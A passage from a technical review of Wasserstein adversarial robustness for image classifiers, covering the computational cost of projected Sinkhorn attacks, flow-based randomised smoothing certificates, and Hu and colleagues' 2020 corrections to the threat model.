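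The projection takes up almost all of an attack's running time. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes an attack that projects flows of mass between pixels and needs no Sinkhorn rounds. With both attacks limited to 30 steps, it was about 160 times faster per image than projected Sinkhorn, although its perturbations were about 1.2 times as large. If the two attacks took similar numbers of steps, the classifier's gradient computations made up less than 1% of projected Sinkhorn's running time.

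Evaluation is also slow. When testing a trained network, Wong and colleagues allowed up to 200 PGD steps per MNIST image and 400 per CIFAR-10 image. When Hu and colleagues ran this attack against a standard MNIST network on a Tesla P100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), it took 34 minutes to process the 10,000 test images.

### The size of a full transport plan

The work in a single round depends on the number of values in the image, n. A round of the plain Sinkhorn iteration consists mainly of two products of an n × n matrix with a vector. Wong and colleagues count eight operations of order n² in a round of projected Sinkhorn. One way to arrive at eight is to follow the budget multiplier ψ, the price of transport, which changes in every round:

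- The algorithm has to rebuild the matrix K for the new ψ (one operation).
- The row step and the column step each multiply K by a vector (two).
- The Newton step needs the current transport cost, which takes an entry-by-entry product with the cost matrix and a product with a vector (two).
- It also needs the second derivative, which takes two entry-by-entry products and one more product with a vector (three).

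The changing ψ also increases memory use. The plain iteration has a fixed K that all the images in a batch can share, but in projected Sinkhorn each image has its own ψ and therefore its own K.

The table gives the number of entries in a transport plan for one image and the memory they take up in single precision (four bytes per entry). ImageNet photographs vary in size, but classifiers usually receive them as 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels. The last two columns are for a plan that moves mass only within a 5 × 5 window.

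| Dataset | Values per image | Full plan | Memory | 5 × 5 plan | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 614,656 | 2.5 MB | 19,600 | 78 KB |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9.4 million | 38 MB | 76,800 | 307 KB |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 22.7 billion | 91 GB | 3.8 million | 15 MB |

A full plan for MNIST fits easily in memory. For a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the matrices K alone would fill 3.8 GB, which a 2019 GPU could hold, but with little room left for the temporary copies that the eight operations create. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the full plan for just one ImageNet image exceeds the memory of most GPUs. They put its size at roughly 28.1 GB, less than a third of the figure in the table. The lower number matches a plan that keeps mass within its own colour channel, which needs three matrices of 50,176² entries instead of one of 150,528².

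More memory would not solve the problem, because the GPU also has to read all these entries. *FlashSinkhorn* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the A100, a widely used data-centre GPU, as having about 80 GB of main memory and a reading speed of about 1.5 TB per second. At that speed, one pass over 91 GB takes 0.06 seconds, so the eight passes in each round take about half a second. An attack with 50 PGD steps and 30 to 40 rounds per step would spend 12 to 16 minutes on one photograph just reading the matrix.

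### Moving mass only within a window

To reduce this work, Wong and colleagues restricted transport to a small window within each colour channel. With a k × k window, each row of the plan has at most k² nonzero entries, so the work per round falls from order n² to order nk². At k = 5, the plan for an ImageNet image has about 6,000 times fewer entries than the full plan.

Projected Sinkhorn reduces computation by more than the number of entries suggests. The cost of a move depends only on how far apart the two pixels are, so K contains the same 25 numbers for every pixel, and multiplying by K is equivalent to sliding a 5 × 5 filter over the image. Image classifiers do this in most of their layers, and GPU software has fast routines for it.

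Wu and colleagues' 2020 methods keep the plan itself in memory, and its entries differ from pixel to pixel. The plan is sparse, but the deep learning software of the time supported general sparse matrices poorly on GPUs, so they stored it as a dense array with n rows and k² columns. Row i lists the amounts that pixel i sends to each position in its window. A corner pixel has only 9 real neighbours in a 5 × 5 window, counting itself, so 16 entries in its row are dummies. Across a whole image, dummies take up about 8% of the array for MNIST and 1% for ImageNet.

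A GPU can process all the rows of this array at once, for example to sort or sum the entries in each. Summing the amounts that arrive at a pixel is more awkward because they are in up to 25 different rows. This did not slow Wu and colleagues' algorithms much, because the algorithms work mostly along rows.

Every transport plan that stays inside the window is also valid without the window, so any adversarial image found with local transport lies within the original Wasserstein ball. However, a failed attack may have missed an adversarial image that requires moving pixel mass farther than the window allows.

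Wong and colleagues tested different window sizes on MNIST, with λ = 1000. Windows of 5 × 5 and larger gave similar results, but 3 × 3 was too small, because even at a radius of 1.83 the attack could not reduce the standard network's accuracy below 2.8% or the ℓ∞-certified network's below 41%.

In that case, raising the radius above 1.41 does not help. The longest move in a 3 × 3 window is one diagonal step, which has a transport cost of 1.41 per unit of mass. Since the total mass is 1, no plan in this window can cost more than that. In a 5 × 5 window, the longest move costs 2.83 per unit of mass, which is more than the largest radius in the MNIST experiments.

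Hu and colleagues noted that the 5 × 5 window cannot represent a shift of more than two pixels. Further PGD steps do not help, because every projection measures transport from the original image. On a black background the limit is strict, since no mass can reach a pixel more than two rows or columns away from the nearest bright one. Where the pixels in between have mass of their own, a chain of short moves can often replace a long one. If pixel 1 sends mass to pixel 3 and pixel 3 sends the same amount to pixel 5, the resulting image is the same as if the mass had gone directly from 1 to 5. When the transport cost is distance, the total cost is also the same. This may be why larger windows made so little difference.

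Two pixels are about 7% of an MNIST digit's width but less than 1% of an ImageNet photograph's. Mass would have to move up to 16 pixels to cover 7% of the photograph's width, which requires a 33 × 33 window and about 164 million entries, 44 times as many as a 5 × 5 window. The work grows linearly with image size only if k stays fixed. If the window grows in proportion to the image, k² grows as fast as n, and the work is again of order n². The window test covered only MNIST, so it gives little guidance on how large a window an attack on photographs needs.

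Wong and colleagues also said that an approach based on Kantorovich duality, a reformulation of the transport problem, could be even more efficient when the cost equals distance. They kept the general form so that the method would also work with other costs.

### The Lambert W function

The count of eight operations does not include the Lambert W function, which the column step evaluates once for each value in the image. The software computes this function with Halley's method, which repeatedly improves an initial guess, so a single evaluation takes much longer than a multiplication.

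Wu and colleagues found that computing the Lambert W function took 26% of the running time of each round for a batch of 100 MNIST images, 28% for 100 CIFAR-10 images and 32% for 50 ImageNet images. They measured this on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

Lambert W takes up such a large share of each round's running time because transport is local. With a 5 × 5 window, each evaluation of Lambert W comes with about 200 elementary operations on the transport plan, compared with more than a million for a full ImageNet plan. Even if Lambert W took no time, though, each round would run only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

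### Larger images need weaker regularisation

The number of rounds per projection also depends on image size, through the strength of the entropy term. The imbalance that Wu described gets worse as images grow, so larger images need a smaller γ (a larger λ = 1/γ) to keep the projection accurate.

In Wu's example of a uniform image with n values, the entropy term has size ln n and the squared-distance term has size λ/(2n), so λ has to grow as 2n ln n to keep the two equal. The table compares this value with the settings Wu and colleagues tried.

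| Dataset | λ at which the terms are equal | Largest λ that ran | Smallest λ that failed numerically |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |

On MNIST, the setting of 1,500 worked only for radii up to 0.3. The comparison is crude, because real images are not uniform and the distance depends on the size of the gradient step. But on all three datasets the algorithm failed before λ was large enough to balance the two terms. The algorithm could run with a much larger λ on ImageNet than on the other datasets, probably because a total mass of 1 spread over 150,528 values makes each value tiny, so exp(λwⱼ) overflows only at a larger λ. But the required λ grows about 340-fold from MNIST to ImageNet, while the largest λ at which the algorithm ran grew only about 130-fold.

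As on the smaller datasets, raising λ increased the number of rounds. On ImageNet, projections averaged 42 to 43 rounds with λ = 100,000 and 71 to 72 with λ = 200,000. The larger λ also strengthened the attack. At a radius of 0.005, a standard network's accuracy fell from 72% without an attack to 52% with the smaller λ and 38% with the larger one. The test used only 100 photographs.

Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller problem, where they could check the answer. They generated two random 20 × 20 pixel images a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 apart, and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection ends on the surface of the ball, at a distance of 0.5. With λ = 1,000, projected Sinkhorn stopped after 28 rounds at a distance of 0.267. With λ = 5,000, it took 44 rounds and reached 0.402. With λ = 10,000, it took 205 rounds, more than four times as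 many, and reached 0.437, an improvement of 0.035. At 20,000 it failed numerically.

Hu and colleagues found that larger gradient steps made their version of the attack stronger up to a point, but also made the Sinkhorn rounds converge more slowly. On MNIST, the attack took 1.8 hours with a step size of 0.02 and 3.0 hours with 0.08.

They also reduced the number of rounds by starting each projection from the final dual variables of the previous PGD step, which are usually close to the new solution, instead of resetting them. This cut the time for their version of the projection on the MNIST test set from 78 to 38 minutes without weakening the attack.

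### A rough estimate for ImageNet

Wong and colleagues did not train a network on ImageNet. The estimate below is a new one, which scales up their timing on CIFAR-10. With a 5 × 5 window, a round for a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images took about 0.02 seconds on a Titan X graphics card:

1. At 30 to 40 rounds, one projection of a batch takes 0.6 to 0.8 seconds.
2. An attack of 50 PGD steps takes 30 to 40 seconds per batch.
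3. The 50,000 training images make 500 batches, so an epoch takes 4.2 to 5.6 hours.
4. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images, with 49 times as many values in each. If the time grows in proportion to both, an epoch takes 220 to 290 days.

By this calculation, training for 200 epochs would take five to seven weeks on CIFAR-10, which is slow but possible, and well over a century on ImageNet with a single card.

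These figures assume that every attack uses all 50 steps, whereas Wong and colleagues stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. Stopping early probably saves a lot of time at the start of training, but it saves less as the network becomes robust and more attacks run to the last step. The figures also assume that ImageNet needs no more rounds than CIFAR-10. With the 42 to 72 rounds that Wu and colleagues recorded, the estimate rises to between 300 and 520 days per epoch.

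The estimate is probably too high because it assumes linear scaling. The 5 × 5 plans for a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images take up only 31 MB, which a Titan X can read eight times in less than a millisecond, but the measured round took 20 milliseconds. Some of the difference comes from Lambert W and temporary copies. A GPU also takes time to start each operation, however small the image, and that time would not grow 49-fold.

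Current GPUs would lower the figure. Wong and colleagues used a Titan X but did not specify which of the two cards with that name. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 336.5 GB per second for the older GTX Titan X and 480 GB per second for the later, Pascal-based Titan X. Ye and colleagues give 1.5 TB per second for the A100, which is about 3 to 4.5 times as much. If the attack sped up by the same factor, an ImageNet epoch at 30 to 40 rounds per projection would take about 50 to 90 days on one A100, and 10 to 19 days on a card with five times the A100's bandwidth.

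Bandwidth is only a rough guide to projection speed. Wu and colleagues found that even the ranking of two projection methods on ImageNet changed when they moved from a P100 to an RTX 2080 Ti.

Each image is projected independently, so the work is easy to divide among GPUs. A hundred A100s could finish an epoch in half a day to a day, and fifty epochs in about three and a half to seven weeks.

Better software could also help, but recent progress on Sinkhorn iterations does not directly apply to the projection. Ye and colleagues sped up the ordinary iteration by having the GPU process the matrix in small tiles in its fastest memory, so it never writes out the whole matrix. Their program ran up to 32 times as fast as the best earlier software that also avoided storing the matrix. However, it requires a cost such as squared distance, and the square root in the plain distance, which Wong and colleagues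 used in their main experiments, breaks the algebra behind the method. The program also computes transport between two known sets of points, whereas a projection has to find the second image during the computation.

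## A certified defence by adding noise to pixel flows, October 2019

Unlike adversarial training, a certificate guarantees robustness to every attack within its radius. Wong and colleagues looked for one in 2019 and explained why the methods they knew could not provide one. In October of that year, two researchers at the University of Maryland published a certificate that uses random noise and needs no projection.

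### Why intervals fail for a Wasserstein ball

Many certification methods start with an interval of possible values for each pixel, then use the intervals for each layer's inputs to compute intervals for its outputs. Most of the difficulty comes from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's input interval lies on one side of zero, the unit acts as a linear function. If the interval includes zero, the method has to allow for both cases, and the bound gets looser.

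Intervals, which describe an ℓ∞ ball exactly, describe a Wasserstein ball very badly. Take a CIFAR-10 image whose mass is spread evenly over its 3,072 values, so that each holds about 0.0003. Moving all the mass at one value to a neighbouring pixel changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.0003, far less than a radius of 0.1, so every interval has to extend down to zero. The attacker can empty only about 300 values at once, but the intervals do not capture this limit, so together they allow a completely black image. They are also too wide at the top, because the attacker can fill any single pixel from its neighbours using little of the radius. A certificate built on these intervals would have to hold for almost every possible picture.

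Part of the calculation does carry over to the Wasserstein ball. An earlier certification method, based on duality, needs the largest value of a linear function zᵀy over all allowed images z, where y is a fixed vector. Wong and colleagues added an entropy term to this problem too:

minimise −λ zᵀy + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ,

with the same conditions on Π as in the projection. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero now gives β = λy immediately. The column factors therefore stay fixed, and each round updates only α and ψ, with no Lambert W function. Wong and colleagues called this method the conjugate Sinkhorn iteration. It solves the problem at the input, but the certificate also needs bounds on the ReLUs inside the network, and the method still computes those from intervals.

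Wong and colleagues expected the same difficulty with ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can put the entire allowed change into one pixel. But a certificate that did not use intervals already existed for ℓ1 attacks.

### Describing transport as flows between neighbours

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, converted the Wasserstein problem into an ℓ1 problem. They measured the distance between pixels as city-block distance, the number of rows plus columns between them. A diagonal step then has length 2 instead of 1.41, and any longer move is as long as a chain of steps between adjacent pixels. Moves between adjacent pixels are therefore enough to describe the optimal transport, as Ling and Okada had proved in 2007.

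A flow δ assigns one number to each border between two adjacent pixels: the net mass that crosses it. The number is positive for mass moving right or down and negative for mass moving left or up. Write Δ(x, δ) for the image that results from applying the flow δ to the image x. Each pixel gains what arrives from above and from the left, and loses what leaves downwards and to the right:

Δ(x, δ)ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + δ↓ᵢ₋₁,ⱼ − δ↓ᵢ,ⱼ + δ→ᵢ,ⱼ₋₁ − δ→ᵢ,ⱼ.

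The Wasserstein distance is the ℓ1 norm of the smallest flow that turns one image into the other:

W(x, x′) = min of ‖δ‖₁ over all δ with Δ(x, δ) = x′.

An image with n pixels has about 2n borders between adjacent pixels. An MNIST digit has 1,512 borders, compared with 614,656 entries in a full transport plan. If mass stays within its colour channel, a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 299,712 borders and 7.6 billion plan entries.

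In a single row of pixels there is nothing to minimise, because only one flow leads from one row to another. The mass that crosses the border after pixel i is the difference between two cumulative sums:

δᵢ = (x₁ + … + xᵢ) − (x′₁ + … + x′ᵢ).

The row of six pixels from the first section, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), has the cumulative sums 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1, 1. The uniformly grey row has the cumulative sums 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6, 1. The differences between the two sets of sums add up to 1.5, the Wasserstein distance worked out earlier.

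Levine and Feizi then described every image by the flow that produces it from a fixed reference image. If the reference has all its mass on pixel 1, the three rows have these flows:

| Border between pixels | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | ℓ1 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Shifted one pixel right | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
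| Grey all over | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.5 |

The ℓ1 distance between two flows equals the Wasserstein distance between the corresponding rows, so in one dimension a Wasserstein ball becomes part of an ordinary ℓ1 ball.

In two dimensions, mass can also travel in loops. If 0.1 moves clockwise around a block of four pixels, each pixel loses and gains 0.1. The image does not change, but the flow has an ℓ1 norm of 0.4. Infinitely many flows therefore produce the same image, and the ℓ1 distance between two flows may exceed the Wasserstein distance between the images they produce.

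The certificate still works because, for any flow that produces x and any image x̃ at Wasserstein distance ρ from x, at least one flow that produces x̃ lies at an ℓ1 distance of exactly ρ from the flow that produces x. A guarantee for the ℓ1 ball around any one flow that produces x therefore covers the whole Wasserstein ball around x.

### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent label. Levine and Feizi added the noise to the flow. They drew a random number for each border from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ, whose density is proportional to exp(−√2|t|/σ), and moved that much mass across the border. The smoothed score of class i is its average over this noise:

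f̄ᵢ(x) = E[ fᵢ(Δ(x, δ)) ].

Flows are additive, so applying a noise flow to x gives the same image as adding the noise to the flow that produces x. The reference image appears only in the proof, and the program never has to solve a transport problem.

If an attacker shifts the flow by an ℓ1 distance of ρ, the density of the noisy flow changes by a factor of at most exp(√2ρ/σ) at any point. The score of the leading class can fall by at most this factor, and the score of a rival can rise by at most this factor. The leading class i therefore stays ahead for every image within Wasserstein distance ρ if

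f̄ᵢ(x) ≥ exp(2√2 ρ/σ) · max over i′ ≠ i of f̄ᵢ′(x).

This theorem uses an ℓ1 result that Lécuyer and colleagues derived from differential privacy, a theory of how to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person.

Wong and colleagues measured pixel distance in a straight line. City-block distance is at most √2 times as long, so a ball of radius ρ₂ under straight-line distance fits inside a city-block ball of radius √2ρ₂. Substituting this changes the factor in the condition to exp(4ρ₂/σ). In practice, Levine and Feizi computed a lower bound p on the leading class's score and assumed that a single rival received all of the remaining 1 − p. The certified radius is then

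ρ₂ = (σ/4) · ln( p / (1 − p) ).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0115.

The estimate of p comes from a finite sample, so each certificate holds with only 95% confidence. The sample size also limits the radius. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the lower bound on p at this confidence level is 0.9997, which gives a radius of 2.03σ.

### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

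Levine and Feizi used the same network designs as Wong and colleagues and trained them on noisy images. For comparison, they also smoothed MNIST classifiers by adding Laplace noise directly to the pixels. Pixel noise gives a Wasserstein certificate too, because moving mass from one pixel to another changes each pixel's value by the amount moved, so the ℓ1 distance between two images is at most twice their Wasserstein distance.

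The MNIST results below show the smoothed classifier's accuracy, with the share of images on which it abstained because no label was clearly ahead in brackets. The median radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images had a certificate for the correct label. "N/A" means that more than half had no such certificate. Base accuracy is measured on single noisy copies.

| σ | Flow noise: accuracy | Median radius | Base accuracy | Pixel noise: accuracy | Median radius | Base accuracy |
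|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71% (0.04%) | 0.0101 | 97.94% | 98.87% (0.06%) | 0.0062 | 97.47% |
| 0.01 | 97.98% (0.19%) | 0.0132 | 94.95% | 97.44% (0.19%) | 0.0053 | 89.32% |
| 0.02 | 93.99% (0.58%) | 0.0095 | 79.72% | 91.11% (1.29%) | 0.0030 | 67.08% |
| 0.05 | 74.22% (3.95%) | 0 | 43.67% | 61.44% (7.45%) | 0 | 33.80% |
| 0.1 | 49.41% (1.29%) | 0 | 30.26% | 34.92% (9.36%) | N/A | 25.56% |
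| 0.2 | 31.80% (8.40%) | N/A | 25.13% | 24.02% (5.67%) | N/A | 22.85% |
| 0.5 | 22.58% (0.84%) | N/A | 22.67% | 22.57% (1.05%) | N/A | 22.70% |

More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers p. The best median radius, 0.0132, comes at σ = 0.01. The pixel values of a typical MNIST digit add up to about 100, so a white pixel holds about 1% of the mass. The certificate therefore covers moving the mass of slightly more than one white pixel by one pixel.

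At the same p, flow noise should give a radius √2 times as large as pixel noise does. The best radius was 2.1 times as large, because the base classifier also performed better under flow noise. Levine and Feizi explain this by looking at the total brightness of a square patch of k × k pixels. Pixel noise changes this total with a variance of k²σ². Flow noise changes it only where mass crosses the edge of the patch, with a variance of 4kσ². Flow noise therefore has four times the variance of pixel noise for a single pixel, the same variance at k = 4, and a third of the variance for a 12 × 12 patch. A digit classifier probably relies more on whether a region contains part of a stroke than on the exact value of one pixel.

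For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi added independent flow noise to each colour channel:

| σ | Accuracy (abstained) | Median radius | Base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.01% (0.24%) | 0.000101 | 86.02% |
| 0.0001 | 83.39% (0.42%) | 0.000179 | 82.08% |
| 0.0002 | 77.57% (0.66%) | 0.000223 | 75.46% |
| 0.0005 | 68.75% (1.01%) | 0.000209 | 65.12% |
| 0.001 | 61.65% (1.77%) | 0.000127 | 57.03% |

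The largest of these radii, 0.000223, corresponds to moving about two thirds of the mass of one average colour value by one pixel. It is about 450 times smaller than the radius of 0.1 that Wong and colleagues highlighted. Their attack fooled a standard network on 25% of the images even at a radius of 0.01.

At the lowest noise level in each table, the median radius equals 2.03σ, the limit set by the sample size. Sampling ten times as many noisy copies would help there, but only slightly, by raising the limit to 2.60σ.

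The certified radius would probably be smaller for larger photographs. The best σ was about the mass of a white pixel on MNIST and a little less than the mass of an average value on CIFAR-10. If the same holds for ImageNet, where the mass is spread over 49 times as many values as on CIFAR-10, the certified radius would shrink to about 0.000005. This is a rough extrapolation, since Levine and Feizi did not test photographs of that size.

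### Accuracy under the 2019 attack

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifiers with projected Sinkhorn. The most frequent label does not change smoothly with the image, so it provides no useful gradient. At each step, they instead averaged the base classifier's class probabilities over 128 noisy copies and followed the gradient of that average. After each step, they classified the image again with 10,000 copies and counted an abstention as a success for the attacker.

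Levine and Feizi reported their results as curves. On MNIST, with σ = 0.01, the smoothed classifier was more accurate at every radius than the standard network, the network that rounds pixels to black or white, and the ℓ∞-certified network. It outperformed Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained network at small radii but did worse at large ones. On a random sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with σ = 0.0002, the smoothed classifier did much better than the standard network but not as well as the adversarially trained one. They did not compare it with the ℓ∞-certified CIFAR-10 network because they had no code for that network.

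On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. The certified radius is conservative because it uses the √2 conversion and assumes the worst case for the rival classes. The attack radius overstates how much perturbation the classifier can withstand. Wu found that the attack's images lay on average only about a fifth of the permitted distance from the original. If the same was true here, the gap would still be about twentyfold. The 2019 attack also missed weaknesses in adversarially trained networks that Hu and colleagues exposed in 2020, so its failure to fool a smoothed classifier is weak evidence of robustness.

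### Ten thousand evaluations per image

The defence requires less computation than adversarial training does during training, but more when the network classifies images. In each epoch, Levine and Feizi showed the network every training image once, using one draw of noise for each batch. Training this way takes about as long as ordinary training and far less time than adversarial training.

Classifying one image with the smoothed classifier takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. Certifying it takes 11,000, with 1,000 to identify the leading class and 10,000 to bound its score. Certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 therefore takes 110 million evaluations, the same number as 2,200 passes through the training set. Attacking the smoothed classifier on one CIFAR-10 image takes more than 4 million evaluations if the attack runs for all 400 steps, which is probably why Levine and Feizi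 attacked only a sample.

Smoothing still requires a lot of computation. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write that tight bounds usually require 10,000 to 100,000 evaluations per input. Their method approximates the network as a linear function near the image and calculates how noise would affect its output, instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies. This reduced the computation needed for certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by nearly a factor of ten. The method covers ℓ2 perturbations, so using it for pixel flows would require a new derivation.

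### Searching for attacks among the flows

An attacker could also use flows. Projecting onto an ℓ1 ball requires little more than sorting the entries, so PGD on flows would avoid the Sinkhorn iteration. However, the attacker would still have to produce a real image with valid pixel values. In the row of six pixels, a flow of 1/2 from pixel 1 to pixel 2 is well within a radius of 1, but pixel 1 holds only 1/3, so its new value would be −1/6. Smoothing does not have this problem because the base classifier can process noisy images with negative values.

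*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* describes such an attack, the one that ran about 160 times faster than projected Sinkhorn. Each pixel's new value is a linear function of the flow, so keeping every pixel nonnegative requires only a set of linear inequalities. After each gradient step, a standard convex solver finds the nearest flow that satisfies these inequalities and stays within the ℓ1 ball. The inequalities do not limit how bright a pixel can become, although an upper limit would also be linear. The 2021 paper reports only initial experiments, so it is unclear how strong the attack is.

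### Later certificates

The same 2021 paper gives a certificate that needs no noise. If a network's first layer is linear, as in most image classifiers, combining it with the conversion from flows to images produces another linear layer. The result is an ordinary network that takes flows as input, and existing ℓ1 certification methods can analyse it.

This also avoids the interval problem in the first layer. Over an ℓ1 ball of radius ε, a linear function changes by at most ε times its largest coefficient, so no pixel needs its own interval. The coefficient for a border is the difference between the weights of the two pixels it separates. A first layer whose weights change gradually across the image therefore responds little to short movements of mass.

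On 100 MNIST images and a three-layer network, a refined version of this method certified radii about four times as large as smoothing did for a base classifier of similar accuracy, around 98%. The paper describes two refinements:

- The first excludes flows that would make a pixel negative. In an example with a linear classifier, this made the radius about 1.6 times as large.
- The second repeats the calculation with several reference images and keeps the largest radius. Six references gave nearly the same average radius, but the best one varied from image to image.

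FROWN, the certification program behind these results, scales very badly with the number of layers. Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so depth affects only the time each evaluation takes. Neither method has produced a useful certificate for a deep network on photographs.

Better noise could improve smoothing somewhat. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) certified much larger ℓ1 radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than earlier methods did. Their method randomly splits the range of each pixel value and replaces the value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. For digital images, a small number of splits covers every case, so the certificate holds with certainty. They did not apply the method to flows, which would not be straightforward because it replaces values instead of adding noise to them, and an image has no unique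 flow.

An older ℓ1 certificate, which adds noise drawn uniformly between −b and b, would carry over directly to flows and give a radius of b(2p − 1)/√2 under straight-line distance. At the same standard deviation σ and p = 0.87, the radius is 0.91σ with uniform noise and 0.48σ with Laplace noise. When all 10,000 noisy copies in a sample agree, however, it is 1.22σ with uniform noise and 2.03σ with Laplace noise. Switching to uniform noise would therefore help most at high noise levels, where the noisy copies often disagree, but it could not close a gap of two orders of magnitude.

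Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, tested Wasserstein smoothing on electrocardiograms. These signals are one-dimensional, so cumulative sums give the distance directly. Smoothing restored some accuracy on adversarial signals that had all fooled the unprotected classifiers, but the gain was limited beyond a distance of about 0.06. It was very small at every distance on signals where the attacker could change individual values more. They also reported certified accuracies at radii up to and beyond 0.1 with σ = 0.01, but used only 100 noisy copies per signal. At 95% confidence, 100 copies can certify a radius of only about 0.012, so the figures for larger radii are estimates rather than guarantees.

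*Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gave a guarantee for shifts of a whole data distribution, which is a different threat model. For attacks that move pixel mass within an image, no certificate newer than the 2021 one appears to have been published by late 2026.

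## Brightness, clipping and a corrected threat model, April 2020

Certificates covered only tiny radii, which left adversarial training as the main defence at larger ones. In April 2020, Edward Hu, Hadi Salman, Adith Swaminathan and Greg Yang at Microsoft broke both of the networks that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. Their paper won the best paper award at that year's workshop on trustworthy machine learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations. They also found two flaws in how the 2019 attack defined and enforced its threat model, which they had to correct first because a stronger attack would have made one of the flaws much worse.

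### Dimming an image at distance zero

The Wasserstein distance compares two images with the same total mass. Photographs differ in brightness, so Wong and colleagues first divided each image by the sum of its pixel values. This discards brightness, so the distance between an image and a copy at half the brightness is zero.

Hu and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs no gradient or projection. They divided every pixel value in the MNIST test images by 30, and the robust network from 2019 misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. Each dimmed image lies inside the Wasserstein ball around its original, however small the radius.

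In an 8-bit image file a white pixel has the value 255, which the division reduces to 8.5, so a person would hardly see the digit on a screen. The attack is therefore poor evidence that the network fails on images that people read easily, but it does show that the definition allowed images nobody had intended. The accuracies that Wong and colleagues reported do not depend on this loophole, because their 2019 attack multiplied each projected image by the original's total brightness.

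### Clipping after the projection

The second flaw did affect the attack. A projected image can contain pixel values above 1, the maximum for a valid image. Attacks in an ℓp ball solve this by clipping, which replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0. Clipping is harmless in an ℓp ball because the original pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it can only move a pixel closer to its original value. Wong and colleagues also clipped their Wasserstein attacks this way, as did Levine and Feizi.

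Clipping a Wasserstein attack destroys mass. For example, a row of six pixels, (0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), has a total mass of 2.5. If the attack moves all of pixel 1's mass onto pixel 2, the row becomes (0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 1). This moves a fifth of the mass by one pixel, so the distance is 0.2. Clipping then reduces pixel 2 to 1, which leaves (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), with a total mass of 2.

After normalisation, the original is (0.2, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0.4) and the clipped image is (0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). Half of the mass from pixel 1 must move to pixel 6, five pixels away. The Wasserstein distance is 0.6, three times the distance the attacker appeared to have used.

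The 2019 attack seldom left the ball because it often used less than half of its budget. Hu and colleagues were designing an attack to reach the boundary, and when they combined it with the original projection and clipping, the images exceeded the permitted distance by 50% on average and in some cases by more than 200%. Wu and colleagues noticed the same loss of mass in 2020 and corrected it in a separate step at the end of the attack.

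### The corrected ball

Hu and colleagues added two conditions to the definition of the ball:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, Σᵢ x′ᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ, and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i }.

Requiring equal totals rules out dimming, and limiting pixel values makes clipping unnecessary. Together, these constraints can restrict the attacker considerably. An entirely white image cannot be perturbed at any radius, because no pixel can take in more mass. The middle of a stroke in an MNIST digit is often fully white, so the attacker has to move mass outwards into the grey edges and the black background.

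For colour images, the written definition still has a gap. It normalises the red, green and blue channels separately but fixes only the total over all three. An attacker could dim the red channel and brighten the blue one by the same total amount, and the distance would be zero, as long as no value exceeded 1. The attack doesn't do this, because it moves mass only within a channel. Requiring equal totals in each channel would close the gap.

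### An extra dual variable for the brightness limit

The new projection must find the nearest point that satisfies all the conditions at once. In normalised units, the maximum pixel value is r = 1/(sum of the original's pixel values), about 0.01 for a typical MNIST digit. Hu and colleagues kept the 2019 regularised problem, with its weight λ, and added the condition zⱼ ≤ r for every pixel j. The lower limit needs no new condition because z is already nonnegative.

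Each new condition gets its own multiplier φⱼ ≥ 0, which is zero unless the pixel is at the limit. Setting the derivative with respect to zⱼ to zero now gives

zⱼ = wⱼ − (βⱼ + φⱼ)/λ.

The row step and the Newton step for the budget multiplier ψ do not change. The column step now has two cases. As before, write sⱼ for the mass that the plan would deliver to pixel j before the column scaling:

1. Assume that the pixel is at the limit. The plan must then deliver exactly r, so βⱼ = log r − log sⱼ.
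2. Compute φⱼ = λ(wⱼ − r) − βⱼ.
3. If φⱼ is zero or positive, the assumption was right, and both values stand.
4. If φⱼ is negative, the pixel is below the limit. Set φⱼ to zero and compute βⱼ with the Lambert W function, as in 2019.

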